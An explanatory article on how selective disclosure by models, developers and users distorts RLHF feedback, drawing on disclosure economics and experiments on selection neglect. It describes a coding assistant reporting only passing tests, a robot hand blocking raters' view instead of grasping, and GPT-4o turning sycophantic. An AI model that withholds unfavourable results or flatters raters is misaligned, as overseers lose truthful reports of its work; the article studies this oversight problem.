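# How selective information disclosure distorts the human feedback used to train AI systems

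## How human feedback trains a model, and where selection enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. These people, called raters, include contractors paid to compare answers and ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button. Developers use the judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would approve. The AI system then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Chatbot developers use RLHF because people can often recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one or state a rule for one.

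Raters can judge only what they see, which is usually a selection of the relevant information. Selective disclosure means sharing some true information and withholding the rest based on its content. A coding assistant discloses selectively if its closing summary mentions the nine tests that passed and omits the one that failed. A user who reports only bad answers also discloses selectively. Unless someone corrects for these omissions, they distort the training signal.

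### From one comparison to a trained model

The current form of RLHF began with work on simulated agents. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two short clips of an agent's behavior and marked one as better, rated them equally good, or declined to compare them. The researchers left the declined pairs out of the data, so the reward model never learned from pairs that people could not compare.

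OpenAI's InstructGPT project applied the method to chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the project used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Next, a contractor ranked four to nine model outputs for the same prompt, which yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model, trained on rankings for some 33,000 prompts, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

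In the last stage, the chatbot answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot's policy, the rule by which it chooses its outputs, toward higher scores. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started, because a policy optimized hard enough against an imperfect score will exploit the score's flaws. This stage uses no human labels, so it relies on whatever the reward model learned from the raters, right or wrong.

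The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two answers. The logistic function on the right turns the difference between them into a number between 0 and 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores one point higher than B, the chance is 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) points out that only differences count, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Chess ratings similarly predict results from the difference between two players' ratings.

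Training infers the scores from the raters' choices by adjusting them until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If three in four raters prefer A, the best-fitting score difference is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The formula has no term for what the raters knew when they chose. It also leaves a lot of disagreement unexplained. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of raters held out of training with 69.6% accuracy.

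### How developers collect feedback now

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy without first training a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the answer raters chose relative to the one they rejected, measured against the starting model. Lambert shows that DPO still has an implicit reward model, which scores an answer by how much more likely the new policy is to give it than the starting model is. DPO therefore depends on raters' choices as much as methods that train a separate reward model do.

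Developers also replace raters with AI judges, language models prompted to pick the better of two answers. Lambert puts the cost of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the cost of an AI judgment at less than a cent. The same book's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but not very biased, and AI preference data are the reverse. An AI judge that reads only the finished answer lacks the same facts as a person who does so, so the substitution alone does not address selection. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers increasingly train on that check and need no judge, and RLHF is now one of several training stages.

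Human comparisons are still heavily used, and the leading companies treat them as a competitive asset. A developer typically buys them from a vendor. Lambert describes a small contract of about $500,000 that delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. The raters compare outputs from a recent version of the model being trained, because comparisons of another model's outputs help less. They often rate the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, and developers usually reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". The chosen answer may be incorrect, because raters only have to prefer it to the alternative they were shown.

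Products also collect feedback through thumbs buttons and by occasionally asking users to choose between two answers shown side by side. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. So for most systems, outsiders can't check what the raters saw.

### Bayes' rule and the reported test

On the standard view, a careful rater should use Bayes' rule to draw conclusions from what is on the screen. The rater starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

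Suppose that 60% of the programs a coding assistant writes are sound and 40% have a serious bug. A sound program passes any given test 90% of the time, and a buggy one 50%. A rater picks one test at random and sees the program pass it. The probability that a program is sound and passes is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, and the probability that it is buggy and passes is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. The pass therefore raises the probability that this program is sound from 60% to 0.54 / 0.74, or about 73%.

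Now suppose the assistant runs three tests and reports one that passed, if any did. The report is still true, but a sound program would lead to it 99.9% of the time and a buggy one 87.5% of the time (if the tests pass or fail independently). The same arithmetic now gives a 63% probability that the program is sound. Bayesian updating uses the probability of *seeing* a pass, which depends on the disclosure rule, or how the assistant picks what to show. A rater who assumes the reported test was picked at random gets 73% and overrates the program by ten percentage points.

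### Four points of selection

The test report is a case of selection by the model, which chooses what its output reveals. An assistant that has worked on a task for an hour returns a few paragraphs that leave out nearly everything it did. Training then reinforces whichever omissions raters happen to like, even if the model does not intend to mislead them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) recounts a case from robotics. Researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched two-dimensional images. The hand learned to block the viewer's line of sight to the object instead of moving toward the object, and the raters could not tell the difference. The condition in which raters see only part of what a system did is called partial observability, and there are now formal results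 on when it misleads training.

Developers also select, because they choose the prompts, outputs, layout and instructions that raters see. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) adds that they choose who rates, how to validate the raters' work and how to merge conflicting judgments. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", because raters had to guess too much about how people would eventually use the text. Instructions direct attention without hiding facts, so they are not selective disclosure in the strict sense, but wording and layout can still change the labels.

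When feedback comes from a live product, users can rate only the answers, model versions or recommendations that the platform chooses to show them. OpenAI, for example, describes giving a candidate model to a small number of users and comparing thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

Finally, people choose whether to give feedback. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 covers data from users who explicitly send feedback, for instance through the thumbs buttons, and from users who otherwise allow the company to use their data. The first group excludes people who close the window without sending feedback.

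In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. The model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell how much of the harm came from which users gave feedback and how much came from what those users liked.

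### Why more raters remove noise and leave bias

Selective reporting is harder to detect than fabrication. Anyone with the log can catch an assistant that reports a pass for a failed test. But if the assistant reports only that test 4 passed, and it did, checking the claim turns up nothing wrong. The checker would need the results that the assistant left out, and would have to know they existed, to detect the omission.

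Selection also differs from random label noise, which arises because raters misclick, get tired and differ in taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists such errors separately from verbosity bias, where longer answers look more helpful, and confidence bias, where raters prefer a fluent wrong answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes another systematic bias, toward answers that endorse the user's stated view. This bias can arise because agreement feels supportive or because the rater shares the user's misconception.

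Hiring more raters reduces random error in the feedback, but it doesn't remove an error that all the raters share. Suppose fully informed raters would split evenly between two answers, A and B. With 100 independent raters, the share choosing A will typically miss 50% by about five points. With 10,000, it will typically miss by about half a point. Now suppose A omits an awkward fact, every rater reads that same version, and the omission raises the chance that a rater chooses A from 50% to 53%. The share among 10,000 raters will then be about 53%, give or take half a point, instead of 50%.

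*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to raters who work under sustained distress. If a fraction f of the labels comes from affected conditions, and those conditions shift the probability of a choice by δ, the average shifts by f × δ, however many raters there are. With the paper's illustrative values of f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the shift is three percentage points. Nobody has yet measured the proposed effect, but the formula holds whatever the cause. When the model selects what to disclose, f can be close to 1, because everyone who rates the answer reads it with the same information missing.

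Correlation among raters is a separate problem. By the formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This makes the average less precise without shifting it. Breaking up the groups would not remove a bias that all the raters share.

In practice, a reward model averages mostly across thousands of different comparisons, with few votes on each. Errors unrelated to the text largely cancel, but an error that correlates with some feature of the text, such as a missing caveat, does not. The fitting procedure can't distinguish that error from a real preference for answers without caveats.

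Training the policy can then enlarge the error. A shift from 50% to 53% corresponds to a score difference of 0.12. In the idealized solution that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, this difference multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, the trained policy produces A about 53% of the time at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3, and the policy produces A about 77% of the time.

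Apparent noise in human labels may not be random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found in two RLHF datasets that raters' inconsistency was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This is in tension with the rule of thumb that human data are low in bias, although that rule means only that people are less biased than AI judges. The reversals do not show which verdicts were right, and filtering raters is another decision by the developer, about whose judgments count.

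## What a rational rater would infer from selected evidence

Economists have studied selective disclosure since about 1980, usually with sellers, managers or prosecutors deciding what to show. They call the party with the information the sender and the party who judges it the receiver. In RLHF, the AI system is the sender and the rater is the receiver. In most of their models, the receiver applies Bayes' rule without error, so the results give an upper limit on what a rater could learn from selected evidence. Laboratory experiments test how close people come to this limit.

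### One result from three tests

Suppose a system is equally likely to be good or bad. A good system passes each test 80% of the time and a bad one 40%, independently of its other tests. The rater sees one result, and the rating is the rater's probability that the system is good.

If the system picks the test at random, a pass leads to a rating of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.667, and a failure to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. Good systems pass more often, so their average rating is 0.583, compared with 0.417 for bad systems.

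Now suppose the system, like the coding assistant earlier, runs three tests and shows a pass whenever it has one. A good system has at least one pass 99.2% of the time and a bad one 78.4%. A rater with selection neglect treats the result as a random draw, so they still put the probability that the system is good at 0.667 after a pass and 0.25 after a failure. Most systems, good or bad, now get the higher rating. A rater who knows the disclosure rule puts the probability at 0.992 / (0.992 + 0.784) = 0.559 after a pass. After a failure, this rater puts it at 0.036, because the system shows a failure only if all three tests failed.

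| What the rater sees | Good system, average | Bad system, average | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random test | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| A pass if there is one in three; rater ignores selection | 0.663 | 0.577 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| A pass if there is one in three; rater knows the rule | 0.554 | 0.446 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| All three results | 0.692 | 0.308 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Selection raises the naive rater's mean from 0.50 to 0.62 and roughly halves the gap between good and bad systems. Knowing the selection rule brings the mean back to 0.50, but the gap is still smaller than it would be with one random test, and less than a third of what it would be with all three results. The rater can correct the inflation but cannot recover the lost information, because good and bad systems mostly produce the same report, a single pass.

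Whether the best of three results is more informative than one random result depends on how hard the tests are. If good systems passed only 20% of tests and bad ones 5%, a pass would be rare enough that an informed rater would learn more from the best of three (a gap of 0.14, against 0.05 for one random result). Seeing all three results would still be at least as informative.

Rating inflation cancels out in RLHF if it raises every rating equally, but not if systems report differently. With a naive rater, a bad system that selects which test to show gets an average rating of 0.577, almost the same as the 0.583 for a good system that shows a random test. Training on these ratings rewards a system for changing how it reports as well as for getting better. If the rater knows each system's reporting rule, selection does not raise ratings on average, although it still raises a bad system's average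 rating from 0.417 to 0.446 and lowers a good system's.

### Why the average belief stays put

The mean of 0.50 is no accident of these numbers. For any report r, the probability of seeing r times the probability that the system is good given r equals the probability that both are true. Adding this up over all possible reports gives back the original probability that the system is good:

Σ P(r) × P(good | r) = P(good)

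In the example, the rater sees a pass 88.8% of the time and a failure 11.2% of the time. The rater's belief is 0.559 after a pass and 0.036 after a failure, so the average is 0.888 × 0.559 + 0.112 × 0.036 = 0.50, which equals the prior. Selection can raise a Bayesian's belief in some cases only by lowering it in others.

This holds only if the rater starts with the right odds and assumes the right disclosure rule. A rater who believes the system ran three tests when it ran ten gives a mean rating of 0.557, so some inflation returns. Too much suspicion also distorts ratings. If the system ran one test and reported it candidly, a rater who assumes it picked the best of three gives a mean rating of 0.35.

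### Unraveling

So far, the disclosure rule has been fixed in advance. When the sender instead chooses what to show after seeing the results, the receiver can also ask why the sender did not show more. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller whose box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet or be vague, but cannot lie. A seller with seven apples would earn more by announcing "at least seven" than "at least six", so buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six. They take silence to mean an empty box. Vagueness therefore gains the seller nothing, and buyers learn the true number without any law that requires disclosure, a result economists call unraveling.

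Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* breaks the process into rounds, using students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 disclose their averages, the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better by disclosing. Once they do, the silent average drops to 2.45, and students between 2.45 and 2.9 would also do better by disclosing. This continues until silence implies an average of 2.0.

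Grossman proves the general result by contradiction. Suppose two sellers whose products differed in quality made the same statement. Buyers would pay a price between the values of the two products, so the seller of the better product would get less than it was worth. That seller could have stated the exact quality and received the product's full value, so the two would not have made the same statement.

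Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives another proof for a salesman who can hide data but not falsify them. It relies on the fixed average:

1. The salesman could always show everything. Whatever he shows instead must therefore leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would.
2. Averaged over all cases, the buyer's estimate equals the starting estimate, under full disclosure and under any other reporting strategy the buyer understands.
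3. If one set of estimates is never below another and both have the same average, they must be equal in every case. The salesman therefore conceals nothing that matters to the buyer.

Unraveling requires strong conditions. Disclosure must be free, the receiver must be able to check what the sender discloses, and the receiver must know both what the sender wants and that the sender has the information. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A rater who reads an assistant's summary can rarely verify that it is complete.

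Even a small downside to disclosing stops the process early. In Smith's treatment, the sender who is just willing to disclose gains exactly enough to offset that downside. If disclosing were as bad for a student as losing 0.1 grade points, students below 2.2 would stay silent.

Limited attention matters more for raters. Milgrom also analyzes a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. In equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing strategy), the salesman can always show the k best, while the buyer assumes that each hidden item is no better than the worst one shown. The three-test example has this form, with k = 1 and N = 3. The buyer still loses information despite being as sceptical as possible. With ten tests and one pass shown, a fully informed rater would give good systems 0.502 on average and bad ones 0.498. In a coding assistant's closing summary,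 N is very large and k is small.

### When the sender may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's later earnings. In the paper's best-known model, investors can't be sure that the manager has any information, and a manager without any can't prove it. Silence might then mean that the manager has nothing to disclose, so investors can no longer treat it as the worst news.

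Let p be the probability that the sender has nothing. An informed sender discloses any result above a threshold T and hides the rest. At the threshold the sender is indifferent, so T must equal the receiver's estimate after silence:

T = [p × μ + (1 − p) × F(T) × m(T)] / [p + (1 − p) × F(T)]

Here μ is the average quality of all senders, F(T) is the share of senders whose quality is below T, and m(T) is the average quality of those senders. The formula is a weighted average of the quality of senders who have no evidence and the quality of those who are hiding it.

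Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a quarter of senders have no information. The other senders then disclose their results only if they are above a threshold of 33.3. Half of the silent senders have no information and average 50, while the other half are hiding bad results and average about 17. The receiver can't tell them apart and rates them all 33. The mean rating over all senders is still 50, because the senders with no information are underrated by about as much as those hiding bad results are overrated.

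Even a small chance that silence is innocent can let many senders hide bad results. Smith proves that the threshold always lies below the average quality and rises with p, the chance of innocent silence. With the same even spread, a 1% chance puts the threshold at 9.1, and about 9% of all senders hide a bad result. Similarly, an assistant that reports no tests may have run none, or may have run some that failed. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same effect when a test sometimes comes back inconclusive, as flaky software tests do.

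A late disclosure can reveal earlier concealment. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider investors who learn bad news from another source. If managers then release information showing that the news is less bad than feared, investors can conclude that the managers had been withholding it. Similarly, an assistant that produces a test log only after a user reports a crash reveals that it had been withholding the log.

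Senders may also choose which test to run. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that sellers settle on the test and disclosure policy that give buyers the lowest possible opinion of a seller who discloses nothing. Simple pass/fail certificates are therefore likely to dominate the market, even where a more detailed test would tell buyers more. The paper also finds that a social planner could give buyers better information by raising the certification standard.

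### Persuading a receiver who knows the rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) shows that a sender can gain from a receiver who knows the disclosure rule, even though the average belief can't move. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so with no evidence the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that fully reveals guilt or innocence leads to convictions in 30% of cases.

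The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates three in seven of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge, who knows exactly how the investigation works, puts the probability of guilt at 50% in those 60 cases and convicts. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent and go free. The judge's average belief that a defendant is guilty is 0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 0% = 30%, as Bayes' rule requires.

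No investigation can get more than 60% of defendants convicted. The judge convicts only when she believes the probability of guilt is at least 50%, and since her estimates must average 30% across all cases, they can reach 50% in at most 0.30 / 0.50 = 60% of them. The judge gains nothing from the evidence. Acquitting everyone is right in 70 cases out of 100, and following the investigation is also right in 70, because it frees 40 innocent people and convicts 30 guilty ones.

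The prosecutor benefits because the verdict changes once belief in guilt reaches a threshold. If the sender's payoff were equal to the receiver's belief, like the ratings in the three-test example, no disclosure rule could raise it on average. Thumbs buttons and chosen-or-rejected labels have thresholds too. Suppose the rater in that example approves any system that is more likely good than bad. A rater who sees one random test approves 60% of systems. A rater who sees the best of three, and knows it was selected that way, approves 89%, including 78% of the bad ones. The mean belief is 0.50 in both cases, so labels can be inflated even when the rater updates correctly and beliefs are not inflated on average.

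The prosecutor's success depends on two commitments that Kamenica and Gentzkow let the sender make, to remain only partly informed and to disclose everything the investigation finds. A prosecutor who could write any report after seeing the results would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore the reports. If the prosecutor already knew who was guilty and could prove it, and the judge knew this, unraveling would bring the conviction rate back to 30%. A trained model is partly like a committed sender, because its policy stays fixed while raters judge a batch of outputs. But commitment persuades a rational receiver only if the receiver knows the rule the sender has committed to, and raters see only the policy's outputs.

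### Further tests in private

Few senders can promise to stop testing. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) uses drug companies as its motivating example, because they pre-register some trials and run others after approval. Legal duties to report do not solve the problem, since only 40.9% of the 4,209 trials that had to submit results to the US drug regulator did so within the required year.

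In their model, the sender publicly commits to a first test and discloses its result. The sender can then run more tests in private, up to a limit that only the sender knows, and show whichever results look good. If the receiver knew the limit, the private tests would not harm the sender's credibility. A sender known to have three more tests available could run three uninformative ones and show them all, proving that nothing is hidden. The sender would then get the full commitment payoff, the most that a prosecutor-style sender could achieve.

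When the receiver is unsure of the limit, the answer depends on whether the sender would want to show more after the best first test. The prosecutor would not, because the judge already convicts after incriminating evidence, and no further test can help after exonerating evidence. The 60% conviction rate therefore remains an equilibrium no matter how uncertain the judge is about other investigations.

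Adding a middle option changes this. Suppose the receiver takes action 0 if the probability of a good state is below one third, action 2 if it is between one third and two thirds, and action 3 above that, and the sender wants the highest number. At a belief of one half, the receiver chooses 2. The sender could then privately run a test that reveals the state, show a good result to raise the action to 3, and hide a bad one to keep it at 2. A receiver who foresees this treats silence as evidence of a bad state, so silence lowers their belief below one half. Dai and colleagues call beliefs that unravel in this way non-credible. They prove that if the best first test leads to a non-credible belief, and the receiver considers enough different limits plausible, the sender gets strictly less than the commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

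The proof compares senders with different limits on how many tests they can run. A sender with one extra test can copy a sender without it, then use the extra test to reveal the truth only when doing so raises its payoff. Each extra test therefore adds to the payoff. Payoffs have a ceiling, so with many possible limits, these increases can't all occur if the sender also gets the commitment payoff. If the receiver is nearly certain of the limit, however, an equilibrium close to the commitment payoff exists. By the same logic, a thumbs button resembles the prosecutor example, and a five-point scale gives a system with a middling score a reason to look for another flattering result.

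The conclusion depends on what receivers may believe after seeing unexpected evidence. Arieli and Stewart (2025), whom Dai and colleagues discuss, find that the sender can always get the commitment payoff in at least one equilibrium. Their definition of equilibrium lets a receiver keep doubting a state after unexpected evidence has proved it. Dai and colleagues rule that out, which seems the better assumption when a rater can check the evidence.

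Losing commitment hurts the sender but can help the receiver. If the receiver thinks any number of private tests is possible, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything at the start, because the receiver would assume the worst about anything less.

### Large samples

Selection can do harm even when there is enough data to leave little room for luck, as Gao (2023) shows in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*. The sender has a large data set and can delete records but not invent them, and the receiver doesn't know how many records there were. The sender deletes records until the rest look like a complete data set from a better source.

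With the pass rates from the three-test example, a bad system that runs 1,000 tests gets about 400 passes and 600 failures. If it deletes 500 of the failures, it discards half of its data and is left with 500 results and an 80% pass rate, which is what a good system would get from 500 tests. In general, the worse source needs r times as much data to imitate the better one, where r is the largest ratio, over all possible outcomes, of an outcome's frequency under the better source to its frequency under the worse one. Here r = 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.

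The deleted records need not all be failures. In one of Gao's examples, with r = 1.5, a poor rain forecaster starts with 1,500 records. It keeps all 600 correct predictions of dry weather and deletes 350 of its 450 false alarms. It also deletes 100 of its 300 correct predictions of rain and 50 of its 150 misses, because the proportions would otherwise look wrong. The remaining 1,000 records match a good forecaster's in every respect.

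The receiver can detect the imitation only from the size of the data set. In a simple version of this example, with even starting odds, Gao finds that a receiver who sees more than two thirds of the largest possible data set can be certain that the forecaster is good, because no poor forecaster could have that much left after deleting. A data set smaller than one third of the maximum lowers the probability that the forecaster is good to 31%, however good the data look. This scepticism hurts good forecasters with little data and benefits poor ones with plenty. The less the receiver knows about how much data the sender started with, the more the sender gains from imitation.

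Reading the disclosed records more closely would not help, because their proportions are the same as in an honest report. The rater needs to know how many records there should be. If the testing software logs that it ran 1,000 tests and the report contains 500 results, the rater knows that 500 are missing and can assume the worst about them, as Grossman's buyers do about an unlabeled box.

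## How people depart from Bayesian updating when evidence is selected

Selective disclosure does limited harm to a receiver who notices that evidence is missing and asks why. In experiments, many people do neither, even after being told exactly which evidence they will and won't see. People also misjudge the strength of unselected evidence, and some of these errors make selective disclosure less effective.

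### How people read silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unraveling in a simple laboratory game where a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, so senders had good reason to withhold bad news.

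Even partial trust in silent senders stops unraveling. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every sender can prove their own. Receivers rate silent senders halfway between the overall average of 50 and the true average of those who stay silent. Senders below 33.3 then do better by staying silent, and receivers rate them 33.3 although their average quality is 16.7. The threshold is the same as in the earlier example of Dye's model, but here no silent sender is underrated, so the mean rating rises from 50 to 55.6.

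*Mind The (Information) Gap* (Sah and Read) uses six experiments on missing product information to separate two mistakes that receivers can make. Consumers often fail to distinguish information that a seller withheld from information that is missing by accident. Even when they realise the seller withheld it, they guess generously. If a student reports two As and a B and leaves out a fourth grade, a fully sceptical employer assumes an F, a generous one might assume another B, and an inattentive one averages the three visible grades.

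Consumers in these experiments assumed the worst about missing information only when the display both made the withholding very obvious and let them compare several profiles side by side. RLHF raters often see two answers side by side, but the screen normally doesn't show what each answer left out.

Markets show similar behavior. Film studios often skip advance screenings for critics when they expect bad reviews. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, whose work Sah and Read summarize, found that these films at first drew more viewers than they would have with a poor review. Some moviegoers may never have looked for reviews, so the case doesn't show whether they failed to notice that reviews were missing or noticed and excused it.

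Another study in the same summary looked at salad dressings when fat labeling was voluntary. Nearly all low-fat dressings stated their fat content, compared with 60% of those with intermediate fat and 20% of those with high fat. If intermediate-fat and high-fat dressings were equally common, about two thirds of the unlabeled bottles would be high in fat. A shopper should therefore have treated a missing label as evidence of high fat, but not as proof.

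Experience can make people more sceptical about undisclosed information. In a 1989 asset-bidding experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, buyers assumed the worst about undisclosed quality only after several rounds. People can also be harsh from the start if silence looks deliberate. John, Barasz and Norton found that people assumed the worst about someone who ticked "choose not to answer" when asked, for example, about cheating on taxes. An AI system's summary does not mark each omitted fact in this way.

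### Averaging what is on the screen

In these disclosure games and markets, receivers had to guess the sender's motives. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) removed this guesswork by giving subjects a computerized information source with a known rule. The computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and subjects estimated their average. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The source then showed them every remaining number on the side of 100 they had guessed. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to reach three.

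Subjects had to pass a quiz on this rule before starting. They also had good reason to be accurate, because an estimate ten points off earned nothing if the computer picked it for payment.

In one task, the first number was 150, and the source then showed 110, 150 and 110 to subjects who had guessed "above". The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so their expected value was 70, and the best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The 74 subjects in this treatment gave a mean answer of 119.4. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, a value the other subjects could have worked out. The control group's mean answer was 109.8.

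Enke places each answer on a scale of neglect, χ (the Greek letter chi):

estimate = (1 − χ) × Bayesian answer + χ × average of the visible numbers + random error

A χ of 0 means full correction for selection and 1 means none. The mean of 119.4 corresponds to χ = 0.47. Across all eight tasks, selection raised χ by 0.4 to 0.6 relative to the control group and cut expected earnings on the estimates from €10.32 to €6.33.

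These averages combine subjects who responded very differently. For 60% of subjects across three treatments with selected evidence, the most common answer was either fully Bayesian or fully neglectful. Only 53% of subjects answered consistently enough to have a stable type, and 87% of those, a little under half of all subjects, were exactly at one of the two extremes. Subjects without a stable type varied from task to task but still neglected selection on average. If raters divide in the same way, they should disagree when something important is omitted, and a developer with several raters per comparison could use that disagreement as a warning sign.

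Difficulty with the arithmetic explains little of this. When Enke asked subjects directly for the average of ten draws that were all above or all below 100, almost 80% got it right. In another treatment, without selection, the computer drew eight numbers and showed four at random, so the best guess for each hidden number was 100. Many subjects still averaged only the four they could see, and the distribution of neglect was statistically indistinguishable from the one under selection. Many people seem not to think about the information they aren't shown.

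Enke then varied how hard the visible numbers were to process. In a simple version, every number was 70 or 130. In a complex version, the low numbers were still 70, but the high numbers were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. The analysis covered tasks in which subjects had first seen a high number, so any hidden number was a 70 in both versions and correcting for it was equally easy. Neglect was still 0.2 to 0.3 higher in the complex version. Subjects took longer on that version, but they apparently spent the extra time on the arithmetic. A rater checking a long technical answer may likewise have little attention left for what it omits, though this extrapolates from a task with only a handful of numbers.

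A one-sentence on-screen instruction to pay attention to the numbers they had not seen reduced subjects' average neglect of selection from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Seventy-five subjects completed six practice tasks and learned the true average after each one, but they then neglected selection as much as subjects without practice.

This is consistent with the learning in disclosure games because the lesson there is easier to learn. Players in those games can see the silence, and bad news keeps following it. Enke's subjects saw only that their estimate had been wrong, by an amount that also depended on chance, and had to work out why.

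### A regression for updating errors

Economists usually measure departures from Bayes' rule with a regression that David Grether introduced in 1980. It uses odds, the probability of hypothesis A divided by the probability of hypothesis B:

ln(stated odds) = a + c × ln(likelihood ratio) + d × ln(prior odds) + error

The prior odds are the odds of A over B before the person sees the evidence, and the stated odds are the odds the person gives afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. For a perfect Bayesian, a = 0 and c = d = 1. If c is below 1, the person reacts too little to the evidence (under-inference), and if c is above 1, the person reacts too much (over-inference). If d is below 1, the person gives too little weight to how common A is (base-rate neglect). The constant a measures any lean toward A or B that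 doesn't depend on the evidence.

In a classic example from the psychologist Ward Edwards, one urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random, draws twelve chips with replacement, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%. The correct answer is 97%, because the four extra red chips multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The intuitive answers correspond to values of c between 0.25 and 0.41.

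Daniel Benjamin's 2019 survey of such experiments found that under-inference was by far the dominant error. In experiments that paid for accuracy and started from even odds, c averaged 0.38. It averaged 0.86 after a single draw, so the shortfall was much larger with bigger samples. People also tend to underweight the prior odds. A person can make both errors at once, responding too little to new evidence and giving too little weight to what they knew before.

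Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) point out in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that these experiments covered only part of the range of evidence strength. In every surveyed paper that gave people one draw from a symmetric pair of urns, the draw pointed to the right urn at least 60% of the time. They also tested weaker evidence. Five hundred participants saw one card from either a green deck with more spades or a purple deck with more diamonds, and estimated which deck it came from. Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but when the card was less than 60% reliable, participants inferred too much from it, and they treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were.

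The proposed explanation is that people know which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they adjust their guess toward a middling value. If S is the absolute value of the log likelihood ratio, the average perceived strength in this experiment was about 0.88 × S^0.76. This equals the true strength when a card is about 64% reliable. People over-infer from weaker cards and under-infer from stronger ones. A single value of c therefore depends on the strength of the evidence used in the experiment.

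The pattern also appeared outside card games. In another study, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the result, and underreacted in the fourth.

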